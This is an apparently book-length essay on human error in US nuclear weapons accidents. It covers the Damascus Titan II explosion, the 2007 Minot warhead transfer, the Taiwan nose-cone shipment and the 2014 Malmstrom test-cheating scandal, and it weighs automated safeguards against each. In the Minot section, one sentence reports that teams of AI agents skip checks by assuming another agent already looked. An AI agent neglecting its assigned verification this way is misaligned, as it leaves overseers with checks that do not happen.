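The blast threw the silo's 740-ton door about 600 feet. According to Knight, the oxidizer then also exploded and hurled the warhead into the air. The warhead landed near the entrance gate, damaged but basically intact, and investigators detected no leak of radioactive material. Livingston, who was 22, died of his injuries that day. Kennedy landed 150 feet from the silo with a broken leg and survived.

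Grunewald said that the warhead was never in danger of detonating. Reese's description of warhead safety partly supports this. The flight sensors in nuclear weapons include accelerometers, which must register the push of a rocket motor for a required length of time. An explosion pushes hard but briefly, so the Damascus accident was much less like a launch than the Goldsboro accident was like a bombing run.

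### What the verdict of human error covered

Two Air Force boards attributed the accident to human error. An independent committee then reviewed the whole Titan II programme and concluded in January 1981 that human error, not mechanical failure, had been at fault in every fatal accident at a Titan II site. It considered the system reliable but unforgiving.

Dropping the socket was a common kind of slip, but using the ratchet was a violation if Knight is right that the men knew the rule. Her article ends by urging readers to stick to the mandated tool. That is sensible advice, but the torque wrench might not have prevented the accident, because it is designed to control tightness and a socket can fall off it too. The Defense Department and Park Service summaries mention a dropped socket but no forbidden tool. Hartsell (2006) adds in *Titan missile crisis* that the socket fell after a 16-hour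 day. Fatigue makes people clumsier and less willing to climb back up several flights of stairs for a wrench.

A serious latent condition lay behind both errors: an object dropped from a work platform could reach a tank of toxic, explosive fuel and pierce it. The socket would presumably have pierced a new tank too, though people often also blame the missile's age. The Center for Defense Information, a research group critical of the Pentagon, reported that the Titan's seals were corroding and that leaks were becoming more frequent, but corroded seals don't explain how a socket pierced a tank. The missiles also leaked when they were new. By the end of June 1963, oxidizer leaks had left only two of the first nine missiles in Arkansas ready for even emergency use.

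The site near Damascus had already had one serious leak, in January 1978, when a cloud of oxidizer 3,000 feet long drifted across a highway and four people needed hospital care. The oxidizer leaked from a trailer parked at the site. Heaters were supposed to keep it between 42 and 60 degrees Fahrenheit, but the team that arrived found it at 101. The incident is good evidence that the propellants were dangerous to have around, but because the leak came from the trailer, it doesn't indicate that the missile was wearing out.

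The Titan program had a bad safety record. According to the Center for Defense Information, the Air Force disclosed 125 accidents at Titan sites between 1975 and 1979. With 54 sites, that is nearly one accident per site every two years, although "accident" could cover anything from a small leak to a death. In August 1978, escaping oxidizer killed two airmen at Rock, Kansas. The worst accident was a fire in another Arkansas silo in August 1965, which killed 53 civilian workmen. According to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas, the missile in that silo survived, later went to the site near Damascus, and exploded there in 1980.

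Investigators also blamed the 1965 fire on human error. But Time's *Toll of a Titan* reported that the Air Force had put the warhead in storage before the repairs and left the missile in the silo, with 55 workmen around it. "Human error" accurately describes the cause of the spark, but it is a poor explanation for the death toll, which also resulted from someone else's decision to have the men work beside a missile.

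The committee's word "unforgiving" also describes the machinery, in which a small error could lead to disaster with little chance of recovery. Much of the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents concerns such systems. Aviation Week (1981) reported the panel's finding that the Titan II was safe and in good physical condition, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that a dropped socket could destroy a silo.

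The command failures came later and had little to do with clumsiness. The Air Force had no plan for a punctured tank, so its leaders had to invent one by telephone while the vapour built up. They sent men into the silo without anyone outside knowing the vapour level. The Air Force officially reprimanded Kennedy, then in May 1981 gave him and five of the other men medals for heroism. A congressional inquiry called for better communication with local officials and for a change to the Air Force's policy of neither confirming nor denying that an accident involved a nuclear weapon. In *The Sleeping Giant* (2018), Anthony argues that officials had known for years that living near a silo was dangerous and had refused to inform residents and workers properly.

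### Remedies for the error

The cheapest remedy is a tether, a short cord that ties a tool to the worker or the platform. It would have made Powell's slip harmless, but only if attached to the socket, which separated from the wrench. A tether also depends on people using it, and men who left a compulsory wrench in the truck might have left the cord there too. A net or a rubber skirt closing the gap between the platform and the missile would be better, since it works whether or not anyone remembers it. Most people would not call either remedy automation.

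Remote gas sensors might have saved Livingston's life, though they would have done nothing about the puncture. He and Kennedy went in to read a vapour level, which a sensor could have sent to the surface by wire. The sensors would have had to work in corrosive vapour without creating sparks, and they would have needed a display outside the silo because everyone had left the control room. Even then, a reading at the top of the scale would not have shown the commanders what to do. They already knew by 9 p.m. that the situation was bad enough to evacuate the site.

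A computer did try to help that night. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California ran a service that predicted where an accident would spread radioactive material. Sullivan (1980), in *A Review of ARAC's Involvement in the Titan II Missile Accident*, lists what went wrong:

- The service received its first alert more than three hours after the explosion.
- The first coordinates it received for the silo were wrong. The exact location was classified, so people could not legally give it over an ordinary telephone line.
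- Nobody could say how much nuclear material was involved, or whether it had burned or exploded.
- Building a map of the terrain took more than five hours, including a rerun after a software error. A rounding error then put the local roads and towns five kilometres too far east.
- The first results came ten and a half hours after the explosion, and the laboratory had no number for a fax machine near the site.

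No radioactive material had escaped, so the delay harmed nobody. If some had, the answer would have mattered a great deal, because the winds near the ground and higher up were blowing in opposite directions. A leak at ground level would have spread to the southwest, and the cloud from a fireball to the northeast. A modern computer could do the same calculation almost at once, but someone would still have to call in time, give the right location and know what had happened to the warhead. Those were among the things that failed in 1980.

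A robot doing the routine work would spare people from standing next to the missile, but it could also drop things, and its arm would weigh far more than a socket. People would also have to go into the silo to repair it. The case is much stronger for a robot that enters only in an emergency. If one had gone in to read the vapour level or switch on the fan, the missile might still have exploded, but nobody would have had to be beside it. The robot would need sealed motors to avoid igniting the vapour, and it would have to get past the same locked doors that held up Hukle and Devlin.

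Automated diagnosis would have changed the least, because the team was already visiting to correct the low pressure in the oxidizer tank. Better software might have predicted the drop earlier and let the base schedule the job for the morning, when the team was fresh. That would have been useful, but two men would still have stood on the platform with a heavy socket. Eliminating the visit would have required fixed pipes and a valve that the crew could operate from the control room. However, more pipes would have meant more joints that could leak, and the Titan II already had trouble with leaks.

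### Removing the hazard

All these measures either reduce the number of errors or limit their effects. A tether that works 99 times in 100 still lets one socket fall towards the missile, and the result then depends on what the missile contains. This error was so dangerous because the Titan II held liquid propellant, which could leak. Solid propellant is a firm, rubbery mass inside the casing, so a dropped socket may damage a solid-fuel missile but cannot start a leak.

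The Air Force had deployed its first solid-fuelled Minuteman missiles by 1963 and had 1,000 of them on alert by 1967, alongside the 54 Titans. It kept the Titans partly for their enormous warheads. But by 1980, according to a review of the documentary by the radio station WEAA (2016), Defence Secretary Harold Brown knew that the Titans had survived only so that the United States could trade them away in arms-control talks. If so, the crews were accepting the risks of liquid fuel to maintain missiles that the government was willing to trade away.

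The Reagan administration announced the Titan II's retirement in September 1981, eight months after the committee had found it reliable. The general in charge of Strategic Air Command gave the Senate four reasons. He put safety first, citing the accidents at Rock and Damascus. The others were the cost of upgrades, a preference for smaller and more accurate warheads, and silos weaker than newer ones. Retirement was a much more complete remedy than any new device in the silo, but the Air Force did not remove the last missile until May 1987, more than six years after the explosion.

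People also made mistakes with solid-fuel missiles. In December 1964 a technician working on a fuse at a Minuteman silo in South Dakota caused an explosion in the launch tube. A colleague who arrived later told the Associated Press (2017) that the man had been removing the fuse with a screwdriver, which touched metal on both sides and caused a short circuit. The accident report gives a different account of the moment but also states that he was using the wrong tool. Knight describes the same kind of violation at Damascus 16 years later, with a liquid-fuel missile. Solid fuel also did not remove every source of fire. In May 2008 a build-up of hydrogen gas caused a fire at a Minuteman III site run from F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming. The fire did about $1 million in damage but, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, did not reach the missile.

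Designers can also remove hazards from the warhead. Reese describes a conventional explosive for newer warheads that will not go off on impact or in a fire. A warhead with that explosive is much less likely to scatter its nuclear material if it is thrown out of a silo, whatever human error caused the accident.

Removing a hazard also works without anyone having to predict the error that would trigger it. Designers add a tether only if they foresee someone dropping a tool, but replacing liquid propellant removes the danger of a puncture whether it would have come from a socket, a ladder or a robot. A military can't remove every hazard this way, because some, such as the nuclear warhead, are the purpose of the system.

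### The missile that stopped during its test

On the night of 16 May 2014, a Minuteman III missile assigned to F.E. Warren stopped working during a diagnostic test. A maintenance team went to find out why and caused about $1.8 million in damage to the missile. Nobody was hurt. According to Air Force Global Strike Command (2016), which now runs the land-based missiles and bombers, the team chief was properly trained for the task but "mistakenly performed an action not directed by the technical guidance".

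In that description the error looks like a mistake, since the team chief apparently meant to do what he did and wrongly thought it appropriate. It happened in work that automation tends to leave to people. Nobody needs to touch the missile while a test runs normally, but when the test stops, a team has to handle a fault that the equipment could not resolve and that the manual may not cover well. Comparing the error rates of the test equipment and the technicians would therefore be unfair to the technicians, who get the harder cases. As automatic tests improve, the faults left for people may become rarer and stranger, and the technicians will have less practice with them.

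Software that checks each proposed step against the manual might have stopped the team chief. Checking steps is a much more modest task than repairing the missile, and it would have left him free to think. But the software would have been only as good as the manual. If the manual had no answer for the fault, the software could have blocked the wrong step without suggesting a right one, or a tired team might have taken the lack of a warning as approval.

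The Air Force decertified all three team members, retrained them and returned them to duty. It also changed the training course, warned the other missile wings and strengthened the technical guidance, which suggests that the manual had contributed to the accident. Further details of the accident, including what the team chief did, remain classified.

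## The Minot warhead transfer of 2007

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber flew six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, and nobody at either base knew they were on board. The failure consisted entirely of muddled paperwork and skipped checks, with no leak, fire or broken equipment. This makes Minot a more promising case for automation than Goldsboro or Damascus, because computers are good at keeping track of things.

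The Air Force was sending its Advanced Cruise Missiles to Barksdale for eventual disposal. Workers at Minot replaced the warhead in each missile with an inert weight, and a bomber then carried twelve missiles at a time, six on a pylon (a detachable rack) under each wing. The Air Force chose this method, which it called "tactical ferry", over ground transport because it would take 8 months instead of 24 and cost $1.6 million less.

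### How the wrong pylon got onto the schedule

The Air Force's own inquiry, Major General Douglas Raaberg's *Commander Directed Report of Investigation*, traced the error to the squadron that maintained Minot's weapons. The squadron planned each week's work on PowerPoint slides, which a very junior airman prepared, and on a more detailed list of tasks. Supervisors signed off the plan after seeing only the slides. They then ignored the printed schedule and, at meetings, copied what the slides showed into blank notebooks.

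The original plan was to send pylons G2203 and G2377. It went wrong over about a week:

1. On 16 August the squadron approved slides that listed G2203 and G2377 for preparation.
2. Some time later a maintenance supervisor substituted G2358 for G2203, because parts in G2358 were due for attention sooner. The schedulers changed the task list but not the slides.
3. The maintenance shop prepared G2358 and G2377. G2203 stayed in its shelter with six W80-1 nuclear warheads.
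4. On 22 August supervisors planned the following week. The slides listed G2203 and G2377 for the trip to the aircraft, and nobody noticed.
5. On 23 August they rushed through another meeting because the building was about to lose power for scheduled work. Someone from the handling section wrote down G2203 and G2377, then copied the numbers onto a whiteboard.

The swap was sensible, and the error was failing to tell everyone about it. The sequence above follows Raaberg's most detailed passage, but Raaberg is inconsistent about whether the printed schedule ever included the change. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes* (2017) gives the opposite account, with the swap on the slides but not on the official schedule. In every version, two documents disagreed and the crews followed the wrong one.

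The squadron was also short of people who might have noticed the error. Its experienced production superintendent was about to retire and had told his superiors that he doubted his replacement could do the job. Raaberg believed that the retiring superintendent would have prevented the error because he knew which pylons the shop had worked on.

### The checks before take-off

A wrong number on a slide should have caused only a short delay, because people were supposed to inspect the missiles before the flight. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, describes four checks of the payload, each by a different group.

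The breakout crew, which opens the storage shelter, had to check every weapon inside before any other work began. To do this, someone shines a flashlight through a small diamond-shaped window in the missile and reads the label on the payload. A warhead's label includes the word "nuclear", while the ferry weight is white and labelled "tactical ferry". Checking a whole shelter should take about 45 minutes, but crews at Minot had got into the habit of hitching up the trailer during the check.

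On 29 August the crew opened the shelter holding pylon G2203 at 8:49 a.m. and had the pylon outside by 9:12. Raaberg thought this was too little time to check the five pylons stored there, and he concluded that nobody had verified the payload of either pylon that left storage that morning. The man in charge said he had told two colleagues to check G2203 and had then asked whether it was "good to go". One of the two denied this, saying he was new and had never done such a check.

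The convoy crew, which tows the pylons, had to check the payload again before connecting the trailer, but neither driver did. The driver who took G2377 admitted skipping the check because he was sure his load was inert, which it was. The drivers also belonged to the same handling team as the people who opened the shelter, so this second check was less independent than the written procedure implied.

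Pylon G2377 had a sheet of printer paper on each side reading "TAC FERRY PACKAGE", and G2203 had none. Minot had once marked inert pylons with placards on several sides and a ring of orange cones. The Defense Science Board found no written rule describing the markings, and over the years they had been reduced to sheets of paper. Raaberg found it "baffling" that nobody noticed the difference between the two pylons. But a missing sheet was a weak warning, because paper falls off and the system relied on people noticing its absence.

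One person, the chief of the maintenance bay, did object. When a supervisor in the handling section telephoned her while the team was still at the shelters, she told him that G2203 had not been through her shop and was not ready. He promised to get back to her, then checked a ferry schedule on a shared computer drive and did not find G2203 on it. He called the team at the shelter, whose chief told him that he had the wrong schedule and that G2203 was on the whiteboard. He found the number there and on another schedule, decided that the team was right, and never called the bay chief back. Raaberg had no doubt that she would have stopped the move if he had.

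The base's munitions control centre also had to approve the move. Its controller had tracking software called MUNSCON, which correctly listed G2203 as carrying nuclear warheads, but he gave permission without checking the software. He said nobody had trained him to check, and his supervisor agreed. Raaberg accepts this in one passage but writes in another that the staff had been taught to use the software.

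The board understood the rules to require the crew chief, who is responsible for the bomber on the ground, to verify the payload before accepting it. But Spencer, Ludin and Nelson (2012), in *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons*, an Air Force-funded study, write that Minot's crew chief had no nuclear training and that no technical order required him to check a load that everyone thought was non-nuclear. The crew that attached the pylons did its job properly and confirmed that every missile's arming device was set to "safe", but its instructions did not mention the payload.

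The aircrew from Barksdale was responsible for the last check. The radar navigator was required to inspect all twelve missiles but looked at only one, on the pylon without warheads. The navigator said that the training had called only for a spot check. Others in the squadron knew of this practice, though most thought that even a spot check should include both pylons. Checking any missile on the other pylon would have revealed the error, since all six there were nuclear.

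### A day and a half

The bomber stood loaded at Minot overnight, took off at 8:40 a.m. on 30 August and landed at Barksdale at 11:23. It sat for about nine hours without a special guard. At around 8:30 that evening, a Barksdale munitions crew came to remove the missiles, followed its checklist, looked through the missiles' windows and found the warheads. G2203 had left its shelter about 35 hours earlier, and nobody at Minot had noticed it was missing.

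According to Raaberg, the crew could not have armed or launched the missiles in flight. They could have dropped them, however, because a B-52 crew can jettison single missiles or a whole pylon to reduce weight in an emergency. Unlike the crew at Goldsboro, this crew did not know they were carrying nuclear weapons. The missiles would have fallen in their safe mode, so a nuclear explosion was very unlikely. But the warheads would have landed somewhere between North Dakota and Louisiana, and the people sent to collect the wreckage would not have known to expect them.

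### Why the checks failed together

Almost everyone who handled G2203 believed that it was inert, so looking through the window seemed pointless. That belief came solely from the uncorrected slides and spread through a notebook and a whiteboard to the people who read them. The supervisor who investigated the bay chief's warning compared records that all repeated the same mistake. Each group could also assume that another had already looked, a problem that researchers have since found in teams of AI agents. The checks were less independent than they looked, as were the four bomb switches that one loose nut armed in 1962.

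The shared belief that the missiles were inert does not fully explain the failure, because the crew at Barksdale held it too and still checked. The checklist was meant to work that way. The board found nothing in the directives to suggest that a crew could check less carefully when it expected a dummy, and a check that people perform only when they already suspect a warhead is not much use for finding unexpected ones.

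The pairing of the two bases was also partly bad luck. Raaberg thought Barksdale's maintenance staff, who all worked from one schedule, would easily have caught the scheduling error. He thought Minot's aircrews would have noticed the warheads, because an officer there had built a training course that covered how to check each missile. Minot sent the course materials to Barksdale, which made little use of them and treated the flights as routine transport. The flight therefore combined Minot's weak scheduling with Barksdale's weak aircrew preparation. These are one investigator's guesses, but they fit the evidence and suggest that either base alone might have avoided the incident.

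At Minot, leaving the slides unchanged looks like a slip. Handlers who knew they had to check the payload and didn't committed violations. The navigator's spot check was closer to a mistake, if that was how the navigator had learned to do it. The flimsy signs and the untrained controller were latent conditions, and the Barksdale crew provided the recovery.

### Drift, inspections and attention

The board's main explanation was procedural drift, in which people depart from a procedure in small steps that each seem reasonable at the time. Hitching up the trailer early saved time, for example, and paper was easier to use than cones. The Air Force had also stopped requiring crews to sign for bomber weapons, by serial number, each time the weapons changed hands. It kept that rule for missile warheads, reasoning that these regularly leave the base. Nobody above the wing, the unit that runs a bomber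 base, had properly reviewed the changes. Some crews had come to interpret the instruction to "verify" the payload as not requiring them to physically look at it.

Minot also kept inert and nuclear missiles in the same shelters, which made it possible to take the wrong one. Spencer and her co-authors say that the rules forbade this until at least 1992. Raaberg says that Strategic Air Command regularly stored them together during the Cold War, and that the rules allowed it as long as units marked the difference. If he is right, the drift affected the markings that mixed storage depended on, but not mixed storage itself.

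Inspectors had noticed very little of this. Minot's bomber wing had passed six nuclear surety inspections since 1996 and failed one, in 2003. *The Air Force's Nuclear Mission* (2008), by the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management under former defence secretary James Schlesinger, reports that every Air Force unit inspected in 2006 and in 2007, up to the Minot incident, passed its surety inspection. That had not happened in the previous 20 years. In 2008 both bomber wings failed. The wings had probably not become much worse in a few months, so a good part of the change must have come from inspectors looking harder.

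Raaberg considered the earlier inspections fair, but he also described units that showed inspectors an "A Team" and kept a "B Team" out of sight. The one sign of trouble he identified came from an unannounced test in June 2007, when a two-person handling crew at Minot failed an evaluation on opening a shelter and checking missiles. The sergeant on that crew was on the team that removed G2203 two months later.

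The board attributed the drift to a long decline in attention to nuclear weapons. The Air Force had abolished Strategic Air Command in 1992 and divided its forces among commands with other priorities. B-52 crews and weapons handlers told the board they spent 5 to 20 percent of their time on nuclear work. New crews got no nuclear training flights. The instructor pilot on the flight to Barksdale had recently graduated with distinction from the Air Force's Weapons School but had never touched a nuclear weapon. Official panels had warned about the decline in 1995, 1998 and 2006, with little lasting effect. Schlesinger's task force reached a similar conclusion and wanted a single command in charge of the nuclear bombers and missiles.

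This explanation is plausible but deserves some caution. Many of the people on these panels had spent careers in nuclear weapons, and they recommended more money, training and senior posts for that field. Spencer and colleagues admit that they could not prove root causes and had to rely on what experts inferred. Declining attention also fails to explain why a crew at Barksdale did the check correctly, even though Raaberg considered its wing the more neglectful of its nuclear mission. Drift explains the missed checks more directly. People had looked through those windows many times and presumably found what they expected, until looking seemed like a waste of time.

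### Would an automated inventory have caught it?

Minot already had an automated inventory with a correct entry for G2203, but the squadron didn't use it. This supports the concern Horowitz and his co-authors raised about organisations with poor safety records.

A better system would require software approval for every move, so that it did not depend on someone choosing to consult it. The software would refuse to release any pylon on a ferry order if the payload record still listed warheads on it. That would have stopped G2203 at the shelter door, regardless of what was written on the whiteboard. It would also be cheap and leave every existing check in place. Its weakness is that it relies on people to update the payload record correctly. If a technician had recorded the warheads' removal under the wrong pylon, the software would have approved the release of six nuclear missiles, and the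 crews would have had even less reason to inspect them with a flashlight.

Many systems that sound just as modern would have missed the error, because they catch departures from a plan and the Minot crew followed a plan that was wrong. A scanner that compared the number on the pylon with the number on the work order would have found a match, since the order was for G2203 and the crew brought G2203. Satellite tracking, which Raaberg suggested might be useful in future, would have shown the pylon travelling where the schedule sent it.

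The alternative is to examine the weapon itself. Raaberg recommended a Geiger counter or similar radiation check on every missile leaving the storage area. Such a check does not depend on the slides, the whiteboard or anyone's memory, and it would very probably have caught G2203. Its result must still be compared with an order, because real warheads sometimes leave storage legitimately, for exercises. It would also create new problems. After too many false alarms, guards would learn to wave trailers through, a broken detector might look just like one that had found nothing, and handlers who knew about the detector might stop looking through the window. The window does the same job without electricity, but someone has to look through it, so a detector that sounded an alarm by itself would have been a real improvement at Minot.

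Software could also have prevented the original confusion by keeping one schedule for everybody, so that a change in one place appeared everywhere. Raaberg recommended a single document, with strict limits on who could alter it. This would have worked at Minot, where the correction was made but did not reach everyone. However, a shared schedule would spread a wrong entry just as widely. The bay chief could object partly because she knew from her own work what had been through her shop, and a base that relied entirely on one shared record might have fewer people with that knowledge.

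### The helicopter batteries sent to Taiwan

A second mix-up, in which automation played a larger part, came to light in March 2008. The United States had sent Taiwan four classified nose sections for Minuteman III missiles instead of helicopter batteries. The sections contained no warheads.

Spencer and colleagues give the fullest account. Twice a year, Air Force software compared stocks across bases and ordered transfers to even them out. In February 2005 it calculated that F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming needed eleven forward sections and had one, so it automatically ordered ten more. Four days after they arrived, a manager three months into the job at Hill Air Force Base in Utah decided that this was too many and had four sent to a warehouse at Hill. Spencer and colleagues do not establish whether the software ordered too many or the manager misjudged.

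Staff at F.E. Warren put the shipping documents inside the container, as the rules required, but failed to mark the outside properly. The container went to the unclassified warehouse, where nobody opened it or returned the receipt, and nobody at F.E. Warren asked why the receipt hadn't come. Later, warehouse workers scanned the barcode and got no result. Instead of opening the box, they guessed at the contents from its hazard classification and labelled it as helicopter batteries.

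The scanner had failed in a fairly safe way by returning no result, but people then supplied a false one. From that point the supply system worked normally. Taiwan had ordered 135 helicopter batteries, and the warehouse shipped boxes whose labels matched the order. Spencer and her co-authors date the shipment to June 2006, while Schlesinger's task force describes two shipments, in October and November. Taiwan reported the error in January 2007 and had to keep asking for fourteen months before the US government acknowledged it.

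A label scanner could not have caught this error once the false label was on the box, and a radiation detector would have had nothing to detect. Opening the container or following up on the missing receipt would have revealed the mistake. Software is well suited to following up because it can send a reminder every day, but someone would still have had to respond, and the people involved ignored Taiwan's reminders for over a year.

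In June 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates asked the Air Force's civilian head and its top general to resign, citing both incidents. The Air Force had already dismissed several commanders at Minot and Barksdale.

### What the Air Force changed, and how it worked

The Air Force's main tracking reform, Positive Inventory Control, was meant to follow each nuclear-related part by serial number for its whole life, so that the Air Force could determine its location and condition at any moment. Ordinary inventory software manages quantities, such as how many forward sections a base has and needs. The Air Force also took over the storage and shipping of these parts from the Defense Logistics Agency, which had run the warehouse at Hill.

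A worker can still put the wrong serial number on a box, but a system of this kind records where each item should be. Four forward sections that left Wyoming and never officially arrived in Utah would show up as missing, even if a box of supposed batteries had appeared in their place. For a pylon like G2203, the system would mostly help after the event. It could reveal that six warheads were gone, but it would not necessarily stop a crew from towing them away.

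Schlesinger's task force supported the system but noticed that the official definition of nuclear-related parts left out some sensitive items, such as missile guidance sections. The task force wanted the same controls for them.

The Defense Science Board's *Independent Assessment of the Air Force Nuclear Enterprise* (2011) examined the results after about two years. It put the risk of another unauthorised transfer of a weapon at "near zero" as long as leaders kept paying attention. It credited this mostly to a return to the old processes, discipline and culture, and very little to new technology. "Near zero" was a judgement based on visits and interviews, not a measured rate, and a few years without another such transfer could not confirm it.

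The board was more guarded about parts. Accounting for them had improved greatly through what it called a heroic effort by the staff, but it warned leaders not to assume that the records were flawless. It was confident in the control of parts that the Air Force had identified as nuclear-related. There may have been others that the Air Force had not identified, and a tracking system cannot detect the loss of an item that nobody has entered. The board thought that the staff needed better data systems and more resources, and that more inspections would not help.

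In 2009 Minot had only 65 days, counting weekends and holidays, that were free of inspections, major exercises, official visits and similar demands. Nearly half of the senior sergeants in nuclear weapons maintenance worked at higher headquarters, where they wrote policy for the rest or inspected them. The 2011 board believed that the extra scrutiny had been right at first but had become counterproductive, because units no longer had time to fix the problems that inspectors found. At Hill, the unit that managed the missile parts had to keep two years of usage data on paper, although all of it was on a computer. The printouts came to about 400,000 pages a quarter, and inspectors checked that all eight quarters were there.

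## The Malmstrom missile officers' cheating scandal of 2014

The increase in inspections after the Minot transfer also put pressure on the officers who would launch America's land-based missiles. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that some of these officers, at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, had been sharing answers to their monthly proficiency tests. The cheating injured nobody and no weapon was lost, but it falsified a regular measure of human reliability in the nuclear force. The officers cheated largely because their leaders expected them never to make an error.

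### The job and the tests

Malmstrom's 341st Missile Wing was one of three wings that each operated 150 Minuteman III missiles at the time. According to the Observer-Reporter's *Air Force nuclear test cheating related to flawed leadership*, a squadron controlled 50 missiles, linked in groups of ten to five launch control centres. The launch officers, or missileers, were typically 22 to 27 years old. A crew commander and a deputy normally kept watch underground eight times a month, working through checklists and waiting for an order to launch.

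Every month, missile officers took three written tests of about 30 questions each and completed a simulator session. Burns (2014) reports in *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* that the shared answers came from tests on "emergency war orders", the messages that direct crews to target and launch missiles. The pass mark was 90 percent. An officer who failed had to retrain and pass a second test before going back on alert. Each wing wrote its own tests, based on that month's training.

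The monthly tests were supposed to keep officers in practice. A separate evaluation, valid for 12 months, qualified them for the job. But *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force* (Fujii-Takamoto, 2016), an Air Force officer's thesis that summarises the official investigation, explains that leaders and crews had come to treat each monthly test as a new certification.

### Two years of text messages

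Four junior officers, whom investigators nicknamed "the librarians", were at the centre of the exchange. They and others sent answers as text messages or photographs, and one photograph showed a classified answer. Officers could have their phones in the testing areas, which made this easier. The Air Force first thought the cheating took place in August and September 2013, but evidence from the phones later showed that it began as early as November 2011 and continued until November 2013.

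No colleague reported the cheating in those two years, and no inspector found it. In April 2013, a Pentagon advisory group led by retired general Larry Welch described the nuclear Air Force as "thoroughly professional, disciplined", according to PBS. Malmstrom failed a nuclear surety inspection that August, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* attributes the failure to errors in an exercise.

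The Air Force discovered the cheating mostly by luck, whereas a crew doing its job caught the error at Minot. Investigators were looking into drug use by two officers at Edwards Air Force Base in California, and messages on their phones led to officers at other bases, including Malmstrom. When the investigators searched the Malmstrom officers' phones for evidence about drugs, they found test answers. The cheating might have gone on much longer if the officers who shared the answers had stayed away from drugs or used different phones.

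The number of officers involved rose as the investigation went on:

- On 15 January 2014 the Air Force named 34. One officer had texted answers to 16 others, and 17 more then admitted taking part or knowing.
- On 30 January, at a Defense Department (2014) briefing, the count was 92, out of about 190 launch officers at the base.
- On 27 March, at a second Defense Department (2014) briefing, it was 100, out of roughly 200. Investigators had by then cleared nine of them.

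Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, had meanwhile ordered a separate investigation under another general. It reviewed 88 cases and substantiated 79. The Air Force's criminal investigators kept the remaining cases, most of which involved classified information. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* gives a breakdown of the 79:

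| Conduct | Officers |
|---|---|
| Sent and received answers | 28 |
| Sent answers | 4 |
| Asked for answers and got them | 9 |
| Received answers | 30 |
| Asked for answers but got none | 3 |
| Knew about it and did not report it | 5 |

At some point, 67 officers, about a third of the launch officers at the base, received answers, though they may not all have cheated. Wilson said in January that some officers had received answers and deleted them, and in March that a few of the 79 had been involved only once. Still, anyone who received answers could have reported it. Deborah Lee James, the Air Force's civilian head, thought that a single person speaking up could have changed the outcome.

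The Air Force removed nine leaders, including the commanders of all three missile squadrons and of the support squadron that ran the tests. The wing commander, Colonel Robert Stanley, resigned. None of the ten had taken part in the cheating, and Wilson said the nine had lost their posts because they should have known what their crews were doing. *A year later* (Lowther, 2015) reports that by February 2015, 16 of the launch officers had lost pay and received reprimands. Most of the others had received milder penalties, and four cases were still open.

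### Cheating on a test they could pass

Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James called it a "terrible irony" that the officers cheated to score 100 percent rather than to pass. They wanted perfect scores because commanders used the scores as the main, and sometimes the only, basis for promotion, so an officer who passed with 95 percent lost out to one with 100.

Commanders had little else by which to judge crews. Fujii-Takamoto points out that a good shift in a launch centre leaves no visible result, since the crew runs its checklists and nothing happens, so only mistakes stand out. Officers with spotless records became instructors and then moved to office posts, so the system also took the most skilled officers off alert duty.

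The expectation of perfect scores was unreasonable. When the Air Force retested its launch officers in January 2014, they averaged 95 percent. An officer with a 95 percent chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, would pass a 30-question test about 94 percent of the time but get a perfect score only about 21 percent of the time. That officer would get three perfect scores in one month about once every 100 months, which is longer than most people spend on a missile crew. Even an officer with a 99 percent chance of answering each question correctly would do so in only two months out of five. An honest officer could therefore pass comfortably for years and still score lower than a colleague who used a phone to cheat.

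The demand for perfect scores was part of what investigators called a "zero-defect" culture. Leaders watched daily operations closely and constantly tested and inspected their units. Their goal, in Wilson's words, was "eliminating all human error". Wilson considered this goal unrealistic, because the missile force relies on redundancy in the weapon system, standard procedures and teamwork. If one officer misreads a message, a colleague or a checklist should catch the error. The tests measured each officer alone, so they left out much of what makes a crew reliable.

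The zero-defect culture also made errors harder to find. Officers believed that any mistake would draw senior leaders' attention and could end a career, so they had good reason to hide their weaknesses instead of working on them. A crew commander who knew that a deputy was weak on a procedure could either train the deputy or help with the test. Investigators found that leaders had tacitly approved of having crew commanders and test supervisors "take care of" junior officers. It was not always clear to a 23-year-old when such help became cheating, but texting a photograph of a classified answer clearly was cheating.

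At Malmstrom, the pressure to avoid slips and mistakes gave officers a reason to commit violations by cheating. The skipped checks at Minot were also violations, but they were mainly a way to save effort, and the cheating was not.

Part of that pressure was a response to Minot. Lowther quotes Michael Morgan, a former missile wing commander, as saying that the events of 2007 and 2008 led to exceptionally difficult inspections with published results when the force was already short of people. Many current and former officers told Lowther that the tighter inspections helped motivate the cheating. The Defense Science Board had warned in 2011 that the extra scrutiny had become counterproductive, and the texting had started by November of that year.

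### Four culprits or a whole culture

Wilson said that the problem was systemic, but also that the cheating would probably never have happened without the four officers at the centre. These explanations are hard to reconcile, and reporters at the March briefing kept returning to the tension between them.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. Investigators found no cheating at the other two missile bases, which had the same pass mark and much the same pressure. If incentives were the only cause, cheating should have turned up there too. Malmstrom's officers also expressed less confidence in the integrity of their tests than officers elsewhere did.

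But the Air Force did not investigate all three missile bases equally thoroughly. Wilson said that it had asked every crew member in the missile force whether they knew of shared test material, and nobody outside Malmstrom said yes. Investigators would have searched phones at the other bases only if the evidence had led there, and it did not. Asking people is a poor way to detect cheating, especially when nobody at Malmstrom had volunteered the information for two years.

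Other evidence suggests the cheating predated the four librarians and extended beyond them. Investigators found that instructors at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, where all launch officers trained, had led some students to expect help on tests once they reached their wings. About three-quarters of the accused were lieutenants, and Tony Carr, a retired Air Force officer, thought they had probably adopted standards they found on arrival. In the investigators' survey of missile officers, 60.2 percent agreed to some extent that their squadron leaders were aware of improper behaviour. One officer described those leaders as "just another generation of cheaters." Officially, no commanders knew about the text messages, and the survey does not prove that they did, because the question was vague and officers answered it after the scandal had broken.

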